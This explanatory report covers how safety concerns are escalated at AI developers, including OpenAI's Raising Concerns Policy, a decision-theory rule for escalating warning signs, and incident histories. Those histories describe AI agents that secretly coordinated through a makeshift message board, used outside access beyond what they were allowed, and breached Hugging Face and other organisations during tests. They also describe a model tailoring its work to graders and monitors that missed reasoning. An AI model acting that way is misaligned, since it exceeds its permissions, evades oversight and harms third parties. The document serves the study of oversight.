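# Internal escalation and early-warning roles for safety staff at AI developers

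## What internal escalation is and who takes part in it

Internal escalation at an AI developer means passing a safety concern from the person who has it to someone with more authority to act on it. It often starts with something small. For example, a researcher is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks in a sealed environment, a set of computers with no internet access. While reading the logs, she finds a page from the public web among the model's working files. She doesn't yet know whether an engineer left an old copy on the machine or set up the network wrongly, or whether the model found a way out. The model's launch is a week away. She could tell the engineer who maintains the environment, her manager, the security team or the compliance office, or she could spend two days checking before she tells anyone.

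She has found a warning sign, which is an observation suggesting that a model, a safeguard or a decision process is becoming unsafe. If her manager starts skipping a review to meet the launch date, that is a warning sign too. Escalation means passing the warning on, whether or not the danger is growing. She can do this through reporting channels, which are defined ways of raising a concern, such as a manager, a compliance team or an anonymous line. A channel can also lead outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients of a disclosure.

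How seriously colleagues and leaders take a safety employee's warning depends on her standing, meaning her access, expertise and reputation. If she built the test environment, her word that a page shouldn't be there may be enough to stop the test, but if she joined last month, they will probably first reply that she misread the log.

An early-warning role is a job or duty that includes both spotting warning signs and getting them to decision makers in time. A researcher who discovers a danger and describes it in a paper a year later has not fulfilled the role, and neither has a compliance officer who forwards every message within the hour but couldn't recognise a dangerous log.

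### Noticing, reporting, deciding and mediating

Raising a concern depends on four functions, and a company can be good at one and very bad at another.

Noticing means seeing a warning sign and recognising it as one. In the researcher's case, that requires knowing that the environment had no internet access. Reporting means telling somebody who can act, in terms they can use. Deciding means choosing whether to stop the test, delay the launch or carry on, for example, and it requires authority. Mediating means helping people who disagree about a warning understand each other and reach an outcome, without making the choice for them. A mediator needs the trust of both sides but not the power to stop anything.

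*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, describes two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time, and according to the employees, the company added no security measures. The employees had noticed a gap and reported it to people with the power to close it, who decided against them, so a better hotline would not have changed the outcome. The account relies on unnamed staff and on messages that the newspaper viewed. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

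Deciding can also fail because nobody knows whose decision it is. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI observed that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its plan of action included defining which behaviours require escalation, naming the teams that must take part in a response, and clarifying who may pause an activity or approve its restart. Without those rules, the researcher with the odd log file could reach the right people and find that none of them was sure they had the authority to stop the test.

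### The people and bodies involved

Safety researchers notice many of the problems. They are part of a developer's safety staff, the employees who study, test or limit the risks of its systems. One OpenAI team is responsible for identifying risks from misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Misalignment Research* emphasizes identifying these risks "far in advance" of any harm. Another team, Preparedness, monitors and predicts what new models can do, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. An engineer with no safety duties may also notice a problem, for example when opening a log.

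Managers usually hear concerns first and settle the small ones themselves. Higher up, one person can be responsible for both research and safety. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that, in July 2026, OpenAI was replacing its head of safety with an executive in charge of both. I think this arrangement could help or hinder escalation, because warnings would reach someone who can halt the research but also has to answer for its deadlines.

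The compliance office checks whether a company follows the law and its own rules, and it often runs the formal reporting channels. Internal safety committees review evidence and advise. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to leadership, while the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, according to the company's update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The board of directors oversees the executives and is the highest level to which staff can take a concern inside the company.

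Outside assessors test models or check safety work while employed by another organisation. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four such organisations would become embedded assessors, with continuing access inside the company. They still hear less than a colleague would. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors from one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. The term "partial insiders", from the essay *Let's have more partial insiders*, is useful for people who have some but not all of an employee's access. Regulators are further removed and depend on what companies file and what individuals tell them. OpenAI (2026) tells its staff in its Raising Concerns Policy, for instance, that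 California's attorney general has a hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems.

### What insiders know, and what makes it hard to speak

Campaigners for better reporting systems argue in *Call on AI companies* that employees are often the first people placed to spot a danger and may be the only ones. One reason is that a developer can use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that catastrophic risks could appear in that period. Employees also have context that outsiders lack. An outsider who obtained the researcher's log would see a web page in a folder and see nothing wrong.

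In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that an employee's private information is about as useful as knowing what a well-connected outsider will know 2.5 months later. They think the most important part concerns how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong and how staff deal with it. Early knowledge of what models can do used to matter more. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release, whereas companies now tend to release models soon after testing them. Companies also restrict what employees can see internally, and employees know little about competitors. Even so, Buck and Anders think that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

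That estimate is rough, as its authors admit, and it measures the average value of inside information for someone trying to make AI go well. A warning sign is different because it may never become public. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed models under test reaching the open internet in late May 2026. The company gave its full public account three months later, because of the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders might still not know if the agents had not attacked anyone.

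The employees who see the most also have a lot to lose. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), a job posting advertised in April 2026, lists a salary of $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and Transformer notes that dismissal could cost them large future payouts. Equity also ties employees' finances together. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) treats a rise in the company's value as a collective reward when discussing why employees might hold back from outside reviewers. An employee whose warning delays a launch therefore costs her teammates money as well as herself. She also has a financial reason to speak early, since a disaster would wreck the value of the same shares, but she would be accepting a certain delay to avoid an uncertain disaster.

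Confidentiality also makes it harder to raise concerns. In announcing its revised concerns policy, OpenAI (2026) said that agreements with current and former employees still forbid them to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. A researcher may not be sure whether that exception covers her log file. Loyalty is another obstacle, because it is harder to report a friend who is doing his best than someone who means harm. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he quit, called his former colleagues smart and hard-working in the same essay in which he judged the company's level of care too low (Business Standard, *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

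### Misconduct and disagreement about risk

Suppose the researcher learns that a colleague broke a written rule by switching off the monitoring to save time. She has misconduct to report, and someone can investigate it by checking the records and interviewing the colleague. Suppose instead that everyone followed procedure, but she and her manager disagree about the risk. Her manager accepts that the model reached the web, thinks this is harmless at the model's level of capability, and wants to continue the test with closer monitoring. She thinks the test should stop. Finding out who did what won't settle their disagreement.

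OpenAI's policy distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Investigators of misconduct try to establish whether a violation occurred, while the aim with a safety concern is to establish whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. An employee can therefore be correct about the danger and still be told that the right people considered it and decided differently.

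Checking only who made a decision, and on what information, has some merit. Honest disagreement is common at a research company, and the company could not function if each dispute led to an investigation. But this kind of check does not show whether a well-informed decision was good or bad.

Even the most senior staff have disagreements of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) places his view within a wider debate at the company. Pachocki did not accuse anyone of an offence. Robinson's complaint is similar, since he wants AI companies to work with the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear power plants. The two employees' emails about monitoring also seem to belong here, because they objected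 to how executives weighed safety against a release date.

The boundary between AI safety concerns and misconduct is less clear than the definitions suggest. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for measuring and containing severe risks. The concerns policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an AI safety concern but counts intentional violations of AI policies as misconduct, and the person reporting usually can't tell whether a violation was intentional. The framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to "track and appropriately investigate" noncompliance, whereas the concerns policy says that its process for safety concerns is not a formal investigation. The same report could therefore plausibly be investigated or be handled only through the safety concerns process.

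Mislabeling a concern causes problems. If the researcher presents a disagreement as misconduct, she accuses colleagues who did nothing forbidden, and they will defend themselves instead of discussing the risk. If a manager treats misconduct as a disagreement, a real violation goes unaddressed. The label may also affect the researcher's legal position. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst, told Transformer that protections designed for reports of broken laws might not easily cover someone warning of a catastrophe that no law yet addresses.

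### Whether anyone has early warning as a job

Companies usually divide the four functions among several posts. One good reason to do so is that the person who raises an alarm shouldn't also rule on it. The drawback is that a warning can fail to get from one person to the next even when each does the job as described.

OpenAI's undated advertisement for a *Frontier AI Risks Lead* probably describes the company's closest equivalent to a dedicated early-warning post. The lead would "spot early warning signs", rank risks and press for changes of course when the data called for them. The listed subjects include misalignment and loss of control, so on paper the job covers both noticing warning signs and much of the work of delivering warnings. However, it focuses on developments outside the company, including industry trends, comparisons with competitors and patterns of abuse. Nothing in the description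 makes this person the contact for staff who find a strange log from an internal test. OpenAI has also advertised for a lead of "incidents and escalations", but despite the title, that post sits in user operations and deals with problems that affect customers.

These advertisements come from a single company and describe the work it hoped to hire for, which may differ from what the person ended up doing. They don't show how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI divide the same work.

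## How early signs of danger are noticed and how they get lost

### What OpenAI staff saw before the breach

On at least three occasions before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, staff saw agents doing things the company had not intended. Some of the dates given for the events in OpenAI's technical report differ from those in early press coverage.

The earliest trace in the logs is from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file of its own to an internal store of software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it needed. More notes followed, and the store became a message board for agents that should have been working separately. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing at this stage.

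The internal team that noticed agents reaching the internet in late May also saw an agent using the message board. The logs show the internet access on May 26, but OpenAI says only that the team's observation came "around the same time". OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told, if anyone. Agents went on using the board for more than five weeks.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network, which intruders use to find machines to attack. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and a way to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, so it continued. OpenAI hasn't said who received that advice or what the reasoning was.

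Press accounts such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concentrate on these two episodes, but staff had another chance in early July. By late on 4 July the agents were using the store so heavily that it stopped working. When responders investigated on 5 July, they found an unauthorised account and other evidence of an administrator-level break-in. They opened a security incident, took the store offline and spent that day and the next repairing it. On 6 July OpenAI told the store's developer about the flaw it had found, and on 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed.

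The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed, or how much the communication between agents mattered, even though responders had identified the board eight days before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the repair wiped the board as a side effect. The agents had built another by 8 July.

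Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attacker had affected its data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which relays a Reuters timeline, reports that employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI's own report includes no finding on the 18th. It says the monitoring tool raised an alert just after noon (UTC) on Sunday 19 July, about unusual activity by accounts linked to the software store. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, not yet knowing that Hugging Face was involved. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company about them.

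On 26 May, OpenAI's agents had already used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July breach, and the agents were doing unrelated work. But anyone who had known about it at the time of the 17 July inquiry would have had a reason to look at OpenAI's own agents first.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have", which is a bigger admission. Nearly all of this history is OpenAI's own account, because METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that investigated the agents' behaviour, concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

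### Anthropic found its incidents months later

At OpenAI several people noticed something and the knowledge didn't travel. At Anthropic, as far as anyone has disclosed, nobody noticed at all.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that three of the company's Claude models attacked the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments. The earliest incident happened in April.

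Anthropic reviewed its test records only because of OpenAI's disclosure. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI first went public, and found suspicious records that same day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. None of the three affected organisations had raised an alarm, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusion.

The incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, but staff found them in about a day once they had a reason to search. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Greg Casar argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but the review depended on another company having an accident and disclosing it.

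The search also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR and disclosed it in its alignment assessment of September 2026. To search quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents, which overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and Anthropic reported nothing else as severe.

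*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. This is why nobody noticed the four incidents earlier. They involved seven runs. If reviewers had looked at a random one in 20 runs, a figure invented for illustration, they would have had about a 30% chance of including any of the seven. They would then have needed to recognise what they were reading, while believing that the environment had no internet connection.

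OpenAI had the same gap in its monitoring. It used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges that those monitors did not cover the tests that led to the breach. According to The Decoder's account of Reuters' reporting, four people familiar with the company's procedures said that tests ran so fast and generated so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. An OpenAI spokesperson said the reports contained several inaccuracies but gave no examples. Both companies seem to have thought of tests as a safe place to find out what a model could do, and so watched them less closely than other work.

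Anthropic caught a much subtler sign in an area it was monitoring. In February 2026, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as evidence that the model was learning to tailor its work to its graders. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from an earlier version and changed the training tasks, even though nobody had been harmed and the notes could easily have passed for a quirk of style.

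The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months after they happened. Meta, Moonshot AI, Google DeepMind and xAI all appear not to have published a comparable account of which employees knew what, and when.

### How a sign gets lost

People often treat a warning sign as a local bug, so they fix the fault and close the ticket. OpenAI's responders did this competently on 5 and 6 July, but they fixed only the flaw they had found. They did not address the fact that agents had spent weeks cooperating to get around restrictions, and the agents were doing it again within two days. People fixing a bug ask how to block the workaround, whereas someone worried about the model would also ask why it kept trying.

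Anthropic made a similar mistake after finding its incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had come to think that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. The open internet connection was a real bug, and fixing it would have prevented all four incidents, but it was also a convenient explanation because it meant that nobody had to worry about the models.

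Sometimes nobody is responsible for following up on a warning sign. The security team sees odd traffic from a test and assumes the researchers running it know, while the researchers assume security would have called if anything were wrong. In Anthropic's case, the gap in responsibility was between two companies, Anthropic and Irregular. Both could have checked the internet connection before the tests or read the network logs afterwards, and Anthropic concedes that neither did so thoroughly enough.

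Different teams can also hold different pieces of the evidence. By 5 July, one OpenAI team had seen the agents on the internet, responders had linked the message board to ExploitGym, and the people handling the outage had found signs of an administrator-level break-in. Other evidence may have existed too. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, and OpenAI had discovered at least two of them on 25 May. In one, a model had found an exposed access key online and used it without authorisation. In the other, a model had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express dates what looks like the same upload to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took seven months to discover it. OpenAI hasn't said whether the people who found these cases ever spoke to the team that saw the message board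 at most a day or so later.

The last way of losing a sign is to get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, they studied the damage, concluded that there was enough margin for safety and cleared the shuttle to fly again. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but they had to overcome years of decisions in which their own organisation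 had called the damage acceptable.

Vaughan's explanation is unsettling because it doesn't depend on anyone acting maliciously. The managers and engineers mostly followed the rules, but their idea of what counted as normal changed in steps too small for anyone to object to.

There are hints of the same process at OpenAI. An unnamed employee told TIME, as The Decoder also reports, that models had broken out of their test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. If staff had come to see escapes as routine, those on call on 27 June had little reason to wake anyone.

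But the on-call staff may have dismissed the alert out of sensible judgement, not because their standards had slipped. ExploitGym is a hacking test, and staff had switched off some safeguards so that the agents would attack as hard as they could. An alert about hacking was therefore not very informative. This explanation is less convincing for the message board, which the responders also found, because the test did not call for separate agents to exchange notes. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons or the number of similar alerts they had closed in previous weeks, and both would be needed to decide between the two explanations.

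Overload can also be mistaken for normalisation. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and a person had to rule on every task its automated monitors flagged. Anthropic found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A reviewer with hundreds of flags to get through can make that mistake without having lowered her standards.

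### When a sign is worth escalating

Most odd log entries are harmless, and a company that held a senior review for each one would have little time for other work. It is therefore easier to say in hindsight that someone should have escalated than to know it at the time. A simple rule from decision theory helps to decide which entries to escalate.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a review, and *L* the loss that acting on the review would avert. Without a review, the company can expect to lose *p* × *L* that it could have saved. With a review, it pays *C*. So escalation is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

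*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a review costs $200,000 in staff time and delay, and acting on it would avert a loss of $1 million. The threshold for escalating is then a 20% chance that the danger is real. *L* covers only the damage that acting would prevent, so if the review would recognise a real danger only half the time, *L* halves and the threshold doubles to 40%. A bad review process therefore makes it rational to escalate less, which is one reason staff stop raising concerns.

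A hypothetical company runs 10,000 tests, of which 200 (2%) are dangerous. Three teams each watch for a different sign of danger. The network team looks for unexplained traffic, the evaluation team for suspiciously good scores, and the infrastructure team for files that nobody remembers creating. Each sign appears in half of the dangerous tests and a tenth of the harmless ones, so it is five times as likely to appear in a dangerous test as in a harmless one.

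The network team will see its sign in 100 dangerous tests and 980 harmless ones. When it finds unexplained traffic, the probability of danger is 100 out of 1,080, or about 9%. That is more than four times the starting figure but well short of 20%, so the team reasonably carries on. The other two teams reason the same way.

But suppose all three signs appear in the same test. If the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one makes the others no more or less likely among dangerous tests or among harmless ones, this will happen in an eighth of the dangerous tests (25) and in one in 1,000 of the harmless tests (about 10). The probability that a test with all three signs is dangerous is therefore 25 out of roughly 35, or about 72%.

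The same sum is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Each sign multiplies them by five:

1/49 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/49, which is a probability of 125/174 ≈ 72%.

The company missed a danger that was more likely than not, even though nobody made a mistake. With a 20% threshold for escalation, no team should have escalated based on what it knew, but someone who knew about all three signs should have escalated immediately. Two signs would have been enough, since together they raise the probability to about 34%.

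A manager needs to know what each team saw so that she can combine their evidence rather than their conclusions. If each of the three teams tells her only "we think there's a 9% chance of a problem", she may average the figures and get 9%, or just hear three people say it's probably fine.

#### Signs that share a cause

The 72% figure depends heavily on the alarms being independent, but one harmless fault can set off several at once. A misconfigured server, for example, might produce strange traffic, give agents access to old answers and scatter files around the system.

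Suppose faults of this kind make all three signs appear together in 1% of harmless tests instead of 0.1%. The company will then see all three in 98 harmless tests as well as in the 25 dangerous ones, and the probability of danger falls to about 20%, right at the threshold. If they appear together in 2% of harmless tests, the probability is 11%. If the signs always appear together, the second and third add no information and the probability is 9% again.

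Anyone who pools warnings should ask whether a single ordinary explanation would account for all of them. Three people who read the same log have only one piece of evidence. OpenAI's warning signs were partly dependent in this sense, because the team in May and the responders in June had both seen agents using a message board. The June finding was therefore less surprising than it would have been alone, but anyone who knew about both should have realised that the behaviour had lasted a month.

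Dependence between the signs can occasionally strengthen the evidence. If a real danger tends to produce all three signs together and harmless faults don't, seeing all three is even stronger evidence than the simple calculation suggests.

#### What false alarms cost

The company could avoid missing combinations of signs by reviewing every test in which any team saw a sign. The table shows how three possible rules perform on the 10,000 invented tests, assuming that the signs are independent and that catching one real danger is worth five reviews (the 20% threshold).

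| Hold a review when | Reviews | Real dangers caught | False alarms | Net benefit, in units of one review's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any team sees its sign | 2,831 | 175 | 2,656 | −1,956 |
| at least two teams do | 374 | 100 | 274 | +126 |
| all three teams do | 35 | 25 | 10 | +90 |

Reviewing everything catches the most dangers but uses far more resources than it saves. Waiting for all three signs wastes very little but misses seven out of eight dangers. The middle rule does best here, even though almost three quarters of its reviews are false alarms and it misses half the dangerous tests.

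The table also leaves out some of the harm false alarms do. Reviewers who have read 2,656 of them will read the next alarm less carefully, much as Anthropic's reviewers came to give too little scrutiny to flags that were correct. Each false alarm also reduces the standing of the employee who raised it and makes her next warning easier to ignore.

The right rule changes if the stakes are higher. If acting would avert a loss worth 50 reviews rather than five, the threshold drops to 2%. A single team's 9% is well above that, so reviewing on any sign becomes the best of the three rules, despite the false alarms. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI tend to think that *L* is enormous, and people who run research schedules deal with *C* every day. Many arguments about whether a colleague is being alarmist are probably about these two numbers, with both sides roughly agreeing on *p*.

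Nobody can run this calculation properly for the alert of 27 June, because OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its staff received or how many turned out to be harmless, and no one knows what probability the staff would have put on a breach. The example does support a much lower bar for sharing a sign than for escalating it. Telling the other teams takes a few minutes, so it makes sense even when a breach is far too unlikely to justify a full review. The researcher with the strange web page in her log might be right not to stop a launch over it, but she would still do well to put it somewhere the network team will look.

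### What OpenAI changed, and whether it works

OpenAI's plan of August 2026 describes automated alerts in the most detail. Monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions now connect to a system that alerts both security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. Sending the same alert to both groups should help prevent each from seeing only part of the evidence. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the person who responds can end the experiment.

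OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. It fits the threshold rule, because pausing one test for a few hours does little harm and so doesn't require much certainty. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

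To close the gap around tests, OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For human observations, which are harder to automate, the company has promised escalation rules that will sort signs by severity, with specific triggers such as an attempt to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. Either trigger would have covered what the team saw in May. As of August, much of this was still a plan, and OpenAI described the triggers as under development.

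On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* gave employees a more general reporting route. Any employee can flag misaligned behaviour for investigation and ask the company to disclose it publicly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express adds that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a report needs further investigation. An engineer who notices a message board therefore no longer has to work out whether it is a security problem or a research problem before telling someone. Whether her report is connected with others about the same agents depends on those leaders.

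The main evidence that any of this works is OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is plenty of time to stop a test. But OpenAI evaluated its own monitoring, and it says it improved the monitor for this retrospective review using hindsight from the investigation, so success on that incident is a weak guide to the next one. The claim also covers only detection, and on 27 June an alert did reach the on-call staff, who understood a good part of what was happening.

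Anthropic ran a similar exercise on its own incidents, with more mixed results. It found that its new monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But its new monitors that read models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying. The model's reasoning included an argument that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. OpenAI's system also relies on reading models' reasoning, although it checks their actions too.

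Cases that nobody prepared for would give better evidence. OpenAI could publish how long it takes, once someone notices a warning sign, for it to reach a person who can stop the work. It could also publish how many signs staff escalate and how many of those lead to a change. Another option is to plant a harmless fake sign in a test log and time the response, as companies do when they test staff with fake phishing emails. OpenAI does not appear to have released figures of either kind.

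## Reporting channels from first report to reply

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) contains the most detailed explanation any developer has published of whom an employee should tell about a warning sign and what happens afterwards. OpenAI issued the policy on 12 January 2026. It was apparently still current in October, when Diario TI cited it in connection with three dismissals in *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026).

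The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Contractors must report to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. The route for a report depends on whether it is about misconduct or an AI safety concern.

### OpenAI's two tracks

Someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI can tell her manager, the compliance team, HR, the legal team or the security investigators. She can also use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports, spoken or written. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigating team. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to work out whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others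 who need to know, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". If the allegations are serious, OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

The person who reported should get an update within 30 days of her report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and later hear as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow. For some complaints, such as those about harassment or retaliation, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated against her.

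The safety track starts with ordinary conversation in settings such as research meetings and launch reviews. OpenAI's reason is that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. This is fair, since a compliance officer is unlikely to know whether a strange test result matters. But an employee can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time, without having to prove that she tried her manager first.

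Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject. They may conclude that the right people have made the decision, or are making it, and take no further action. Or they may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the employee when the review is over.

OpenAI sets no deadlines for handling safety concerns. The two-day acknowledgement, the 30-day update, the conflict check and the later contact about retaliation all appear under the heading for misconduct. OpenAI may also apply them to safety concerns, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

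Anonymous reporting works the same way on both tracks. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify the reporter, and it can send questions to her through the Integrity Line without learning who she is. Anonymity gives her less protection if the details of the report point to her. If only three people ran a test, for example, a detailed complaint about it narrows the likely reporters to those three.

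Staff may also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI, but OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. The policy's European appendix describes limited circumstances in which the law may protect a public disclosure, such as an imminent danger to the public.

### One weak safeguard, reported two ways

Suppose a tester is checking a filter meant to stop a new model from helping people make biological weapons. The filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests in English but only 70% in Portuguese. It is Monday, and the model launches on Thursday of next week.

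In one version of the story, the tester learns that an engineer deleted the Portuguese results from the launch file so that it would pass review. That is an intentional violation of a safety policy, so she reports it as misconduct. She should receive an acknowledgement by Wednesday. Someone without a stake in the case compares old copies of the file and interviews the engineer, who may lose his job. She is due an update within 30 days, which could be 20 days after the launch.

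The investigation also won't settle whether the filter is good enough, because the investigator only has to find out whether the engineer broke a rule. He could answer that correctly and the model could still be released with a filter that misses three in ten Portuguese requests. So the tester would need to raise the filter separately as a safety concern, even though she has already reported the engineer's conduct.

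In the other version, nobody deleted anything. The launch team read the Portuguese results, judged that few people would exploit the gap and planned to fix it a month later. The tester argues against this in the launch meeting, loses, and writes to Compliance. Compliance might consult the same experts who advised the launch team, since the policy mentions no conflict-of-interest check at this stage. If the team had the authority to decide and had seen the results, Compliance can close the review. The tester will hear that the review is over, but OpenAI doesn't promise to give her the reasons.

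Nobody has to make a finding about whether 70% is adequate, because the safety review is not a formal investigation. The tester therefore has no finding to challenge.

Asking only whether the right people had enough information can still help the tester a great deal if the facts are slightly different. Suppose the launch team saw only an average across all languages, a comfortable 95%. The decision would then rest on incomplete information, and Compliance would have a good reason to send the full figures to the Safety Advisory Group before Thursday. A tester who knows how the process works would therefore write mainly about what the decision makers hadn't seen, because a report that says they are wrong about the risk is much easier to close.

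Informality also has advantages. The tester accuses nobody, and a review without interviews or evidence rules could be finished in an afternoon. She also doesn't have to be right about the danger to qualify for protection. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have happened or that a safety concern needs more attention. But a quick, informal review depends heavily on the independence of whoever runs it.

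Neither track has a rule for delaying a launch while a report is open. With ten days left, the tester has to hope that Compliance quickly passes her concern to someone who can delay the launch.

### What the 2024 version offered

The tester would have done worse under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024). Its examples of AI safety concerns covered only violations of laws or company policies. It treated objections to a launch as concerns about "business or policy decisions" and referred them to the teams responsible for the subject, so her complaint about the launch team would have gone to that team or its managers.

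There were no deadlines either. Staff who gave their names when reporting "may be provided with feedback", decided case by case. They could go to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. Transformer criticised the legal team's role, since its lawyers would also have to defend the company if the employee later brought a claim. Giving Compliance the coordinating role in 2026 partly answers this criticism, although staff can still report misconduct to Legal.

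The rewrite dropped two sentences from the old policy. One forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The main text of the new policy contains no such ban, which seems a pity. The other asked people not to conduct their own investigation. Safety researchers are better off without it, because they might reasonably have wondered whether it covered rerunning a test to check a worrying result.

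The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Germany that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already been working on a revision, so it isn't clear how much the recommendations influenced the changes.

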